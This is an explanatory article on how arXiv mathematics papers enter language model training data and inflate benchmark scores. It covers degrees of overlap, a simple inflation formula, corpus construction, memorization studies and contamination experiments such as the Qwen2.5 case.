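# Contamination of language models by mathematics papers in their training data

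## What counts as contamination by a mathematics paper?

Contamination occurs when a language model's training data includes material that lets the model answer a test question without the ability the test is meant to measure. Mathematics papers are an unusual source of contamination. Most new mathematics appears first on arXiv, a free online archive where researchers have posted papers since 1991, usually before journal review. *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2026) points out that these papers are common in the web-scale text collections used to train the leading models. Test makers also take questions from arXiv, because recent theorems tend to be hard and come with proven answers. When a model states the right bound from a 2024 paper, it may have worked the bound out, or the paper may have been in its training data.

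### Training, and where it stops

Given a stretch of text, a language model computes how probable each possible next token is (a token is a word or a piece of one). Training adjusts the model's weights, typically billions of numbers, so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. Developers train a model in two large stages. The first, pretraining, uses an enormous general collection of text. *Olmo 3* (2025), for example, describes an open model whose pretraining mix contains 6 trillion tokens. The second, post-training, teaches the model to follow instructions and solve problems. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, says that pretraining gives a model its language capabilities and post-training makes it an effective assistant. The finished model keeps no separate copy of the texts, only whatever traces they left in its weights.

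The training cutoff is the date after which, according to the developer, little or no text entered the training data. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), a product page, gives June 2026 as the cutoff of a model released on 1 September. That model's data could include a paper posted in March 2026 but not one posted in October. Ai2, the research institute behind Olmo, describes work that tracked how well models predict text from successive periods. In many cases, the predictions began to get worse well before the stated cutoff, so a paper posted before that date may or may not be in the training data.

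### Benchmarks and their questions

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers, used to compare models. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) divides a classical benchmark into a problem to learn, a dataset split into training and evaluation parts, a metric, and a public ranking. This split breaks down for language models because developers train them on whatever data they have gathered, and the benchmark's creators don't control what that data includes.

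Mathematical benchmarks mostly use three kinds of question. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes MathArena, an evaluation platform that makes two of these kinds from recent arXiv papers. A final-answer question has one short answer that a grader can compare with a reference. One MathArena example is about harmonic functions on the unit ball (functions whose value at each point equals their average over any small sphere around it). It asks on how large an area of the boundary sphere such a function and its gradient can both vanish. These questions are easy to mark, but a model can get full credit by guessing or taking a shortcut.

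Written proofs reveal more of a model's reasoning than final answers do, but they are much harder to mark. Marking them often takes an expert, and models used as graders have biases, such as a preference for their own output. Formal proofs avoid this marking problem because the model writes its argument in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step. Lean questions are a good deal harder, however. GPT-6.1 Sol, the best model on the platform overall, scored 90.4% on the October 2026 final-answer questions and 35.8% on the September Lean questions. Remembering a result also helps less in Lean, because the model must still write the proof, while a final-answer question asks only for the result.

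### Four degrees of overlap

Suppose a paper on arXiv defines "braided grids" and proves that a braided grid with n rows has at most 3n − 2 crossings. (Both the grids and the theorem are invented for this example.) The proof counts the crossings twice, once along rows and once along diagonals. A test maker reads the paper and writes a question asking for the largest number of crossings in a braided grid with 40 rows, which is 118.

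The closest overlap is the test item itself. Someone uploads the benchmark to a public site, and the question and its answer, 118, end up in a training collection. A model can then repeat the answer without understanding grids, but the memorized answer no longer helps if an evaluator changes 40 to 41. A reworded copy of the item still counts as this kind of overlap. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) call a training text an exact duplicate when it contains the item verbatim, up to formatting, and a semantic duplicate when learning to solve it is enough to solve the item. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) draws a similar line between exact copies and examples with the same meaning. Reworded copies are harder to keep out. When Spiesberger and colleagues tried the standard filters on duplicates of programming problems,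 none removed more than 6.5% of them.

The source paper can also contaminate a test. The model has not seen the question in training, but it has seen "at most 3n − 2", so it needs only to recall the formula and substitute n = 40. This can happen without a leak of the test, since the formula was published before the test was written, and a filter that searches the training data for the wording of the questions will not detect it. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a study of whether benchmarks measure what their makers intend, ends with a checklist that tells benchmark makers to investigate possible earlier exposure to their source materials, in addition to testing for contamination directly.

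Training data can lack the source paper but still contain text derived from it, such as a later article that cites the bound, lecture notes that set it as an exercise, or a forum answer. A model may recall the result better from these texts than from the paper, because they tend to state it briefly and without forty pages of lemmas. Derivative text can also be generated automatically. Dekoninck and colleagues ran their question-writing pipeline over older arXiv papers and got almost 6,000 questions with solutions, which they then used to train a small model. A model trained on such a set could learn the braided-grid bound even if its data included none of the paper itself.

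Last, the training data may contain only a paper that uses the same method, say one that counts crossings along rows and diagonals for some other family of grids. The model still has to notice that the method carries over and then do the count, which most mathematicians would call doing mathematics. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), who commissioned new research-level questions for the benchmark *SOOHAK*, give a real case. One contributor asked for a number attached to a particular three-dimensional space. The value was not in the literature, and the contributor thought it would be hard to get by merely combining published results. A careful solver could probably get it by strengthening a proof already in the literature, in a way that, as far as the contributor knew, nobody had published.

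This last degree has no clear boundary. Spiesberger and colleagues also count a training text as a duplicate if it supplies the insight that a test problem needs. By that rule, the paper about the other grids contaminates the question if double counting was the only difficulty. There is less reason to count a text that is merely on a similar topic. When they trained a model on the texts most similar to the test items, excluding duplicates, its scores barely changed, though the items were puzzles and short programs, which are very different from research mathematics.

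*DCR* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses another scale, which compares a model to a student before an exam. The student may have seen the questions in other words, learned something about the exam (such as which chapter it covers), seen the questions themselves, or seen the questions with their answers. The scale suits benchmarks whose answers exist only in the benchmark. In one of the paper's experiments, on fake-news detection, research papers about the test set count as a mild exposure, below the bare questions. That order fails for a benchmark built out of papers, because the braided-grid paper contains the answer to every question about the bound.

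### Looking the answer up

All four degrees concern what was in the training data before the test began. A model with web access can also find the braided-grid paper during the test, even if the paper appeared long after the training cutoff. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this search-time contamination in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, a study of models that run their own web searches. They distinguish search results that only point to the benchmark, pages that contain the question's wording or its source article but no answer, and pages that contain both question and answer. A mathematics paper falls between the last two, because it usually contains the answer but seldom the question. Unlike training contamination, search-time contamination leaves web addresses in a log that an auditor can read, and an evaluator can prevent it during the test by turning off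 web access, as MathArena does.

### Contamination depends on the claim

Whether any of this is a fault depends on what someone wants to conclude from the score. Freiesleben and Zezulka take from educational testing the view that validity belongs to the inference drawn from a score, not to the test itself. They write this as M ∧ A → I, meaning that a measurement M supports an inference I only together with assumptions A, and stronger inferences need more assumptions. Almost every inference assumes that the evaluation data are independent of the model.

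A model that has learned from a paper that a braided grid has at most 3n − 2 crossings is more useful to a mathematician who wants to know whether the bound is already in print. But a question about that bound no longer tests whether the model can derive new results, because the model recalls the answer instead of deriving it. Researchers on other tasks have also had to decide which training data counts as contamination. *Multilingual Definition Modeling* (2025), in which models write dictionary definitions, counts pairs of words and definitions in the training data as contamination, but not words seen in ordinary sentences.

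Applied to the invented theorem, the dependence looks like this:

| What the training data held | "It knows the literature" | "It can derive new results with known methods" | "It can invent methods" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test item | contaminates | contaminates | contaminates |
| The source paper | legitimate | contaminates | contaminates |
| Derivative text only | legitimate | contaminates if the text gives the result or the key step | contaminates if the text gives the result or the key step |
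| A paper with the same method | legitimate | legitimate | contaminates |

In the top left cell, a model that has memorised "40 rows, 118" has shown that it knows one line of a benchmark, which is little evidence of how well it knows the papers. The bottom row matters more as claims about models become stronger. It is fine for a student to apply a known technique to a new object, but an answer that does so is poor evidence of originality.

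### A simple model of inflation

For the claim that a model can derive results, one can write down how much recall adds to a score. Let s be the share of questions whose sources are in the training data, q the share of those that the model recalls correctly, and a its accuracy when it recalls nothing. Recall then settles a share sq of all questions, and the model gets the remaining 1 − sq right at its ordinary rate:

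observed score = sq + (1 − sq)a

Subtract a, the score that the model would have got without recall, and the inflation is sq(1 − a).

If s = 0.6, q = 0.25 and a = 0.3, then on a test of 100 questions, 60 have sources in the training data and the model recalls the answers to 15 of them. It gets 30% of the other 85 right, which is 25.5 on average. The score is 40.5%, against 30% without recall. The inflation is 10.5 points rather than 15 because the model would have solved 4.5 of the recalled questions anyway. If a is 0.9 instead, the score is 91.5% and the inflation is 1.5 points. A strong model gains less from recall because it would have solved most of the recalled questions without it. An a of 0.9 is realistic, since GPT-6.1 Sol scored between 90% and 97% on MathArena's final-answer questions in all three editions from August to October 2026.

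Contamination therefore narrows the gap between models' scores. The two models in the example are 60 points apart in ability but 51 points apart on the test. Contamination can also reverse their order. A model with a = 0.35 and no recall scores 35%, below the weaker model from the example, which scored 40.5%. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that when two models have similar scores, the slightly lower score may deserve more trust if contamination contributed less to it.

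The formula also gives a check on other corrections. Xu and colleagues multiply a raw accuracy by one minus an estimated risk factor. For a small Qwen model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, this lowers accuracy from 92.9% to 46.4%, which is worse than random guessing. For recall alone to raise accuracy from 46.4% to 92.9%, the model would have to answer 87% of the questions from memory. Xu and colleagues say that their adjusted figure is not the model's true accuracy.

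This assumes that the recalled questions are otherwise no easier than the rest. If the model's accuracy on them without recall is r, the inflation is sq(1 − r). In the first example, the inflation would fall from 10.5 points to 6 if r were 0.6, and rise to 13.5 if r were 0.1. We might expect r to exceed a, since well-known results are likely to be both easier and more often repeated. Spiesberger and colleagues found that the easier problems on a programming-contest site were more likely to have a duplicate in the training data. The formula also assumes that exposure does not change a, although in their experiments training on duplicates of half a benchmark could raise scores on the other half too.

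Wang and colleagues need a similar assumption when they compare questions with and without leaks, but their own figures cast doubt on it. On one medical benchmark, their agent answered 84% of questions correctly when its searches had only turned up links related to the benchmark, and 62% when it had also opened a page with the question's wording but no answer. The agent probably kept searching when it was already stuck, since rereading a question can hardly have made it harder.

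## How does a model come to know a particular paper?

Developers collect research papers by the million, so for questions about older papers, s, the share with sources in the training data, is probably close to 1. The share of those that the model recalls, q, depends on how often a result occurs in the data, how large the model is, and when the text appears in training. For example, suppose the braided-grid paper appeared on arXiv in 2022.

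### From arXiv into a corpus

Mathematicians usually upload their papers to arXiv as LaTeX, the source code from which a typesetting program produces the PDF, and arXiv offers these source files for bulk download. The source is awkward to use because one paper can consist of several files and authors define their own abbreviations, so a command that means "braided grid" in one paper may mean something else in the next. Anyone building a training corpus has to find the main text, strip out the formatting and discard files that won't parse, and some papers are lost in the process.

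Many developers skip this work and reuse an older collection. In 2023 the company Together released RedPajama, an open corpus that included LaTeX files from arXiv. Proof-Pile-2, a collection of mathematical text, reused the arXiv portion, and Ai2 took it from there for its Olmo models. *Olmo 3* reports that this portion ends in April 2023 and that Ai2 uses it mainly because it keeps the original notation. *ZGCM-1* (2026) describes a newer open model whose developers combined the same portion with more recent LaTeX files. An arXiv paper from 2022 is probably in all of these corpora.

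Measured in tokens, arXiv LaTeX is a small part of the mix. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) and *Olmo 3* give these figures for pretraining:

| Model line | All text | arXiv LaTeX | Other academic documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | about 3.9 trillion | 20.8 billion (0.5%) | 58.6 billion (1.5%) |
| Olmo 3 | 5.93 trillion | 50.8 billion (0.86%) | 805 billion (13.6%) |

The arXiv figure more than doubled, although the underlying text hardly changed, because Ai2 repeated its 21.4 billion tokens of arXiv text. The average paper therefore occurs about 2.4 times in Olmo 3's mix. To choose the proportions, Ai2 trained many small models on different mixes and fitted a formula that predicts test performance from the mix. It tried not to repeat any source more than about four to seven times. Other developers now reuse Ai2's mix. *SwaFlow* (2026), a November study of a different type of language model,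 uses it with the same 0.86% of arXiv text.

The PDFs matter more for recent papers. Ai2's crawler started from academic sites and paper repositories and gathered 238 million PDFs up to December 2024. Ai2 converted them to text and kept 108 million after filtering. A paper posted in 2024 is too late for the LaTeX slice, but the model could still learn it from a PDF on the author's home page. The same paper can also enter the training data by several routes. For example, *ZGCM-1* lists the LaTeX slice, text that the developers themselves extracted from arXiv papers, and scientific documents that Ai2 had converted.

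No such tables exist for the leading closed models. Zhang and colleagues note that most frontier developers do not release their training data, though some release the weights. A closed model was probably trained on a given arXiv paper, since its developer could download the same files as everyone else, but outsiders can't look the paper up in the training data or count its copies.

### One theorem, many copies

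A theorem that interests people soon appears outside its original paper. The author posts a corrected version, and a journal publishes another. Listing pages reproduce the abstract, and a student proves the theorem again in a thesis. Citing papers, lecture notes and forum answers also repeat it.

Language models now also write training text, which adds further copies of a paper's results. *Limite 1B* (2026) describes a mathematical model whose pretraining data includes machine-written textbooks, lecture notes and conversations between teachers and students. *daVinci-LLM* (2026) uses about 5 billion tokens of explanations with working code, which a language model wrote from mathematical web pages. Such text can also spread mistakes. The Limite developers had language models check samples from each source for mathematical errors and used the error rates to decide which sources to include, so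 a single wrong statement could easily survive. A model trained on that text might then confidently repeat the error, for example that a braided grid has at most 3n + 2 crossings.

The duplicates that developers remove are duplicate documents. Ai2 removed duplicates from its web pages in three passes. Deleting exact copies cut 38.7 billion pages to 12.8 billion. Ai2 then removed near-copies, such as the same article under two different page headers, which left 9.8 billion. Finally, it trimmed repeated stretches of text at least 500 bytes long.

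The search for near-copies uses a method called MinHash, which estimates how many short runs of words two documents have in common:

similarity = (runs that occur in both documents) / (runs that occur in either)

Ai2 set out to catch pairs of PDFs with a similarity of at least 75%. Suppose the braided-grid paper has 15,000 words and a later paper of the same length quotes the theorem in a 20-word sentence. The two papers then share 16 of about 30,000 five-word runs, a similarity of 0.05%. The quoted sentence is also far shorter than 500 bytes. If the later paper restates the theorem in its own notation, the overlap may be zero. A sensible filter would keep the later paper anyway, because it is a different paper.

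After removing duplicates, Ai2 repeats the web text that its quality classifier rates highest, because it considers a few extra passes over good text more useful than one pass over poor text. A well-written explanation of a theorem may therefore appear more often in training than in the cleaned collection.

### What the weights keep

A model cannot store all this text. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) cites estimates that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, can hold a few bits per parameter. At two bits, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 could hold 64 billion bits. It trained on about 5.5 trillion tokens, which leaves roughly a hundredth of a bit per token. Most sentences can leave only a faint trace, or one shared with many similar sentences.

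Researchers have mostly studied the extreme case, in which a model reproduces its training text word for word. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) uses a common test that gives the model the first 32 tokens of a passage. The passage counts as memorized if the model produces exactly the next 32 tokens when it always chooses the most probable one.

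Models usually acquire this kind of memory through repetition. *FictionalQA* (2025) tested models on invented documents, which they could not have seen before. At the start, the models almost never completed a document's last 50 tokens correctly. They learned to do so with repeated passes over the documents, but well short of five passes, even the strongest models had not memorized every ending. *Position* (2026), which argues for more research on how models change during training, concludes from several earlier studies that verbatim memorization takes substantial repetition. Many passages that a model seems to have memorized after one exposure turn out to be standard wording that it could have produced without memorizing them.

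*Meta-memorization* reports that large models can memorize a sequence after a single exposure. It also notes that this is hard to test with ordinary text, because a model gets better at exploiting the structure of language while it is memorizing, and the two effects are difficult to separate. The largest models may be able to memorize a mathematics paper after seeing it once, but memorization is much more likely when the training data contains several copies.

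Larger models memorize more. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Carlini and colleagues in which each tenfold increase in model size raised the memorized share by about the same amount. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) compares models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. At the smaller size, exact reproduction was too rare to measure reliably. In one case, a model given 100 tokens of a passage that occurred 128 times in the training data had a 71% chance of producing exactly the next 32.

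The training method can prevent much of this. *Apertus* (2025) describes two open models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, whose developers left some tokens out of the training objective. The models were therefore never trained to predict an unbroken passage, and they showed no verbatim memorization of test passages after up to 128 exposures. The number of copies of a paper in a corpus is thus a poor guide to memorization unless one also knows how the developer trained the model.

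When a paper appears in training also matters. Early experiments suggested that the order of the training data made no difference, but according to *Position*, later work with better methods found that models are more likely to memorize what appears late in training. *Don't Forget!*, however, finds that much of the memorization in a 1-billion-parameter model happens early. Both can be true, because a passage with many copies appears early and keeps appearing, while a passage with one copy is more likely to stay memorized if it appears near the end.

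Word-for-word tests are too strict for theorems, though, because a model can fail to reproduce any sentence of the braided-grid paper and still state the bound correctly. Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring this kind of knowledge in *LUMOS*. They counted how often thousands of names and concepts, including concepts from academic papers, occur in the public training data of OLMo 2. Another language model then wrote four-option questions about passages from the data. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 answered 87% correctly on frequent names and concepts and 54% on those that occur exactly once in the corpus. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 92% and 68%. Guessing would give 25%.

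The rare facts also seem to be harder for a model to recall than to store. When Ye and colleagues added five worked examples to the prompt, the smaller model's score on these facts rose from 54% to 63% with no change to its weights.

These figures probably overstate the effect of one exposure. Common sense is often enough to rule out some of the four options, and there was no matching set of questions about academic concepts absent from the training data. A concept may also occur in the data under another name, which an exact search misses. Finally, *OLMo-Detect* (2026) reports that the larger model was trained for 1.5 passes over the pretraining mix, and the smaller one for a single pass.

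### Questions and answers late in training

Ai2 keeps question-and-answer data out of the first stage of pretraining, partly because this data has an outsized effect on test results. For Olmo 3, Ai2 added it in a later stage called midtraining, which used 100 billion tokens. Post-training then adds more. This is an efficient way for a model to learn a result from a paper, because the text comes late in training and already has the form of a test question.

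*Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (2026) describes fine-tuning a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on 380,292 training records built from mathematics textbooks. Textbooks mostly contain older results, but the same approach works on papers, as the training questions of Dekoninck and colleagues show.

### Documents and procedures

A model learns methods as well as facts, such as the bound for braided grids, and a method may come from thousands of documents. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) tried to find out which documents a model relies on for facts and which for methods.

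The obvious experiment is to delete one document, train the model again and see whether its answer changes. Nobody can afford to do that for millions of documents, so Ruis and colleagues estimated the effect with influence functions:

influence of document x = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

Here θ is the model's weights, f is the log-probability of the answer, and L is the training loss on the document x, which is lower when the model predicts the text better. The matrix H describes how the total training loss curves around the current weights. Training on x moves the weights in the direction −H⁻¹∇L. The document gets a high score if moving in that direction makes the answer more probable.

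The study scored 5 million pretraining documents, about 2.5 billion tokens, for two Cohere models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 simple reasoning questions, which involved two-step arithmetic, finding the slope of a line through two points, or solving linear equations.

The 500 most influential documents contained the answer to 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. For the reasoning questions, they contained the answer twice with the smaller model and never with the larger one. Missing data does not explain the difference, because the sample contained results of individual steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, but in lower-ranked documents.

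Instead, the documents that ranked high showed how to do the calculation. A document that helped with one slope question tended to help with the others, even though the numbers differed. Explanations or programs for computing a slope were among the top 100 documents for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger. The models also relied less on any single document when they reasoned than when they stated facts.

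The main objection is that 2.5 billion tokens are a small sample of the pretraining data, so the documents that mattered for the reasoning questions might all lie outside it. Ruis and colleagues reply that the top documents were clearly relevant, and that the pattern mostly disappeared for control questions that looked similar but needed no reasoning. It would also be odd for a model to depend on a few rare documents for subtraction. That reply is convincing for school arithmetic, but less so for research mathematics. Thousands of documents explain how to compute a slope, but the double count along rows and diagonals may occur in a single paper, in which case the procedure is as tied to one document as the bound is.

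Many questions about papers also require both recalling a fact and applying a procedure. In the question about 40 rows, the formula 3n − 2 is a fact, and substituting 40 is a procedure that the model has seen many times. The written solution will look like reasoning even if the hard part came from memory. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that models can retrieve answers when contaminated data appears often enough. They also chose tasks on which the models were already at least 80% correct, so their findings describe successful reasoning, and models may behave differently on problems that are too hard for them.

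Later results are consistent with these findings. Ye and colleagues tested OLMo 2 on school word problems from its training data and on similar ones from the matching test set. After reinforcement learning, in which a model gets a reward for correct answers, the 32-billion-parameter version solved 90% of the familiar problems and 88% of the new ones. The gap was larger for the 7-billion-parameter version, which solved 80% and 74%. On factual questions, the larger model scored about 80% on material from its training data and 44% on later events. The second comparison exaggerates the difference because the researchers had removed every question about later events that any of their models could answer in open-ended form.

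Two other papers tested procedures more directly. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that models learn language, code and informal mathematics faster if they first train on abstract procedural data that contains no facts about the world. *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning* (2026) gives models a searchable store of procedures taken from earlier solutions, which improves their results in mathematics, science and coding. Both papers show that a method is useful apart from the document in which it first appeared, but not that a model which solves a particular research problem did so by method alone.

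### Which papers a model knows

If repetition drives recall, models should know famous papers best. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, tested this by asking 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, with no instruction to search. Software then checked the 8,913 references against bibliographic databases and scored them from 0 to 1 for accuracy and relevance. For 16 models of known size, this formula explains 60% of the variation in the scores:

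quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

P is the number of parameters, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. The fitted values are 1.48 for α and 0.46 for β. Making a model ten times larger therefore helps about as much as having 1,600 times as many works on the topic. But size doesn't fully make up for a small literature. The best model in the study, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 0.90 on climate change, which has about 1.2 million works, and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32 works.

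Larger models can also correctly cite less well-known papers. Among the references that Llama 3.1 got right, the median paper had 2,419 citations for the 8-billion-parameter version and 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version, though a paper with 806 citations is still very well known.

Niimi (2025), in *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*, found a similar pattern with GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model. Of the 100 references the model produced on twenty computer-science topics, 81 were to real papers. Among those, the similarity between the model's version and the real entry rose with the logarithm of the citation count (a correlation of 0.75), and above roughly 1,000 citations the model's version was almost word for word. Accuracy also differed by field, with much better references on image models than on retrieval-augmented generation, a newer technique in which a language model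 looks up documents before it answers.

When a model doesn't know enough papers on a topic, it often makes up others from familiar parts. Niimi gives an example from marketing that combines surnames of real researchers with a real journal and a plausible title. In the study by Smith and colleagues, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model listed nine references on political science, eight of which were the same 1971 book listed under different years. A small Qwen model used the surname Smith for all 24 topics.

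Age seems to matter too, but its effect is harder to measure. In *GhostCite* (2026), the share of references that are invented rises from 28% for those dated 2000 to 99% for those dated 2025. Recent papers have had less time to collect citations, and some appeared after the models' training cutoffs. But the year on an invented reference is generated by the model. If models tend to give invented references recent years, the rate for those years will be high even if the models know recent papers fairly well.

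Few mathematics papers reach 1,000 citations, and a paper that a test maker picks from last month's uploads has hardly any. These studies suggest that most models would often fail to give such a paper's authors and title correctly, and so that q is low for questions about it. But the studies measured recall of references, not theorems. Names and page numbers are arbitrary, so a model can reliably give them only if it has stored them. A bound such as 3n − 2 is short, other texts repeat it without the full reference, and a model that partly recalls it can check it on a grid with two or three rows. For a result like that, q could be a good deal higher than the model's recall of the reference would suggest.

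## How much does prior exposure raise a score?

The cleanest way to measure the effect of exposure is to train the same model twice, once with the test in its training data and once without, and compare the scores. Researchers have mostly done this with small models, because training a large one costs too much. They have used school and contest problems instead of research papers, since it is easy to add a known number of copies of a problem set. For larger models the evidence is indirect, and researchers disagree about how to interpret it.

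### Counting the copies

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) used MATH, a 2021 benchmark of competition problems whose test set has 5,000 problems with worked solutions. They trained models from scratch in five sizes, from 34 million to 344 million parameters, on educational web text. They replaced some of this text with up to 3,162 copies of the whole test set, keeping the total amount of training text the same.

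With up to 10 copies of the test in their training data, the models scored about as well as models that had never seen it. With around 100 copies, their scores jumped to nearly 100%.

The researchers then reworded the problems in one version of the test and changed only the numbers in another. The models solved at most 2 in 5,000 problems of either kind, even after training on 316 copies of the originals, so they had learned to recite the solutions. However, the uncontaminated models also solved at most 2 in 5,000. Models this small can hardly do competition mathematics, and a more capable one might have made some use of a partly memorized solution.

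Exposure affected the models' loss on the reference solutions much sooner than their scores. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a curve to the loss for each number of copies R:

loss = E(R) + C₀(R) · C^(−α(R))

C is the computing power spent on training, so E is the loss that would remain with unlimited computing power. The fitted E fell from 3.594 with no copies of the test in the training data to 0.0347 with 316 copies. A loss of 3.594 is equivalent to guessing among about 36 equally likely tokens each time. At a loss of 0.0347, the model typically assigns nearly all the probability to the correct token. With one copy, nearly all the models had a loss below 3.594, and Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that one copy of the test can lower the loss more than unlimited training on clean text.

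That extrapolation rests on only five small models. Ordinary web text contains few competition problems, so a single copy of the test may lower the loss partly by teaching the model what such problems look like. One copy did not noticeably raise the scores, though.

It is unclear how these doses translate to a large model. A hundred copies of the test set come to 140 million tokens, which is 2% of the training data of the largest model in the study and about 20% of the smallest one's. If the effect depends on the share of the data, no accidental leak could produce it in a large model, because 2% of Olmo 3's pretraining mix would be about 85,000 copies. If it depends on the number of copies, a hundred is quite plausible for a popular benchmark.

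Both the number of copies and their share of the training data seem to matter. The jump came at around 100 copies even though the largest model had ten times as much training data as the smallest, which suggests that the number matters. But larger models also memorize more easily, which could have made up for the smaller share. In another experiment, the researchers kept the number of copies fixed and trained for up to 16 times as long on new web text. The extra text raised the test loss of heavily contaminated models. In the 93-million-parameter model, about one copy was enough for this to happen.

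Fine-tuning on MATH's separate training problems also gave mixed results. It lowered the test loss of models that had seen fewer than 10 copies and raised the loss of those that had seen more. But it helped on problems with changed numbers in 14 of 17 cases. The contaminated models were apparently getting better at such problems in general while forgetting the solutions they had memorized. A worse test result after fine-tuning may therefore mean that the effect of contamination is fading.

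### Long solutions and random choices

These scores were measured at temperature 0, where a model always chooses the most probable next token. At temperature 1, it picks each token at random according to the probabilities it computed. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of models trained on 10 copies or fewer, but cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40. One token that departs from the memorized solution can lead a model away from it, and models this small have no other way to reach the answer.

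A longer solution gives more chances for such a slip. With 316 copies, raising the temperature to 1 cost the largest model about 45% of its accuracy on solutions of up to 100 tokens and nearly all of it on solutions of 400 tokens. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the loss on the t-th token of a solution is usually close to E + A · t^(−α). The first part is constant, and the second shrinks as the solution goes on, because the text so far makes the rest easier to recall. Adding up these losses gives the probability of reproducing all T tokens:

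P(T) ≈ exp(−E(T − 1) − A(T^(1−α) − 1)/(1 − α))

If E is 0.01 and A is 0, the model has a 37% chance of reproducing 100 tokens but only about a 1 in 20,000 chance of reproducing 1,000. If E is 0, A is 0.1 and α is 0.5, the chances are 17% for 100 tokens and 0.2% for 1,000. But if α is 1.5 instead, the probability never falls below about 82%, however long the solution is, because the risk of error at each token falls fast enough to keep the total risk small. Only heavily contaminated models reached this state.

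### What post-training brings back

Most people use models that have been through post-training. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, tested how this stage changes the effect of leaked test data. They trained four released models with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, two from the Qwen2.5 series and two from Gemma 3, on another 25 billion tokens each. For one version of each model, the first 2 billion tokens included five copies of two test sets, GSM8K (school word problems) and MBPP (short programming tasks).

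The contaminated models' scores rose sharply, then fell over the next 23 billion tokens to about the same level as the clean versions' scores. An evaluator who tested the models at this point would have thought the leak was harmless.

Kocyigit and Yildirim then trained both versions further on the benchmarks' training questions, which did not include the test questions, using either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to predict worked solutions. Reinforcement learning has the model write several answers to each question and makes the better-rewarded ones more probable. After either kind of training, the contaminated models were ahead again, by more than 2 percentage points in almost every case and by at most 4.

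These differences are small. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so for models that score around 60%, the study's formula gives a margin of error of about 3.7 points either way. That margin is probably too wide, since both versions answer the same questions, but it also leaves out chance differences between training runs. No single gap is convincing, but nearly all of them are in the same direction, which is better evidence. Marking errors can be much larger than these gaps. Schaeffer and colleagues found that a widely used evaluation program marked about 30% of MATH's own reference solutions as wrong, a bug its developers fixed in August 2025.

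Supervised fine-tuning widened the gap only on the leaked benchmarks. Reinforcement learning also gave the contaminated models a lead, though a smaller one, on GSM-Plus, which contains edited copies of the leaked GSM8K questions, and on HumanEval, a separate programming test. Kocyigit and Yildirim suggest that reinforcement learning turned some of the leaked material into more general skill. HumanEval is better evidence for this because its tasks have a different origin, whereas GSM-Plus is weak evidence because its questions are so close to the leaked ones.

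### The Qwen2.5 case

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found strong signs that the released Qwen2.5 models had been trained on some test questions, though nobody had put them there deliberately. They gave the models the beginnings of problems from MATH-500, a selection of 500 MATH test problems, and had them continue the text. Given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", one Qwen2.5 model completed the question exactly, with "2²⁴ a perfect nth power?", and then gave the correct answer, 7.

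This table shows how often three models, given the first 60% of a problem, reproduced the rest exactly:

| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveMathBench (May 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (2024) | 54.6% | 20.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base (2025) | 43.6% | 33.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 3.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

AIME is an American high-school contest with 30 problems a year across its two versions. The 2025 contest and this edition of LiveMathBench both appeared after Qwen2.5. When Wu and colleagues gave the models the first 80% of each problem, even Llama completed about one in ten of the AIME 2025 problems, probably because many AIME problems end in a standard phrase. These chance completions disappeared when the models were given only 60%.

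The AIME results also suggest roughly how much exposure raised the score. Over 16 attempts per problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 18.3% on AIME 2024 and 6.9% on AIME 2025. If the two contests were equally hard, recall added about 11 points. Given only the first 40% of each problem, the model scored 14.2% on AIME 2024 and 0% on AIME 2025, so most of its success on AIME 2024 evidently did not depend on reading the whole question. These estimates are imprecise because each contest has only 30 problems, and 14% is about four of them.

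The effect on MATH-500 is harder to estimate. Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 72.2% of the problems correctly when it saw them in full and 53.6% when it saw only the first 60% of each one. It may not have memorized all of the answers that it got right from partial problems, because it could also have recalled the rest of a question and then solved it. If it solved 72% of the questions that it completed exactly, which is its usual rate, it would get 39% right overall, and nearly exact completions could account for much of the rest. We can be fairly sure that these problems were in the training data, but not that the model would have failed to solve them otherwise.

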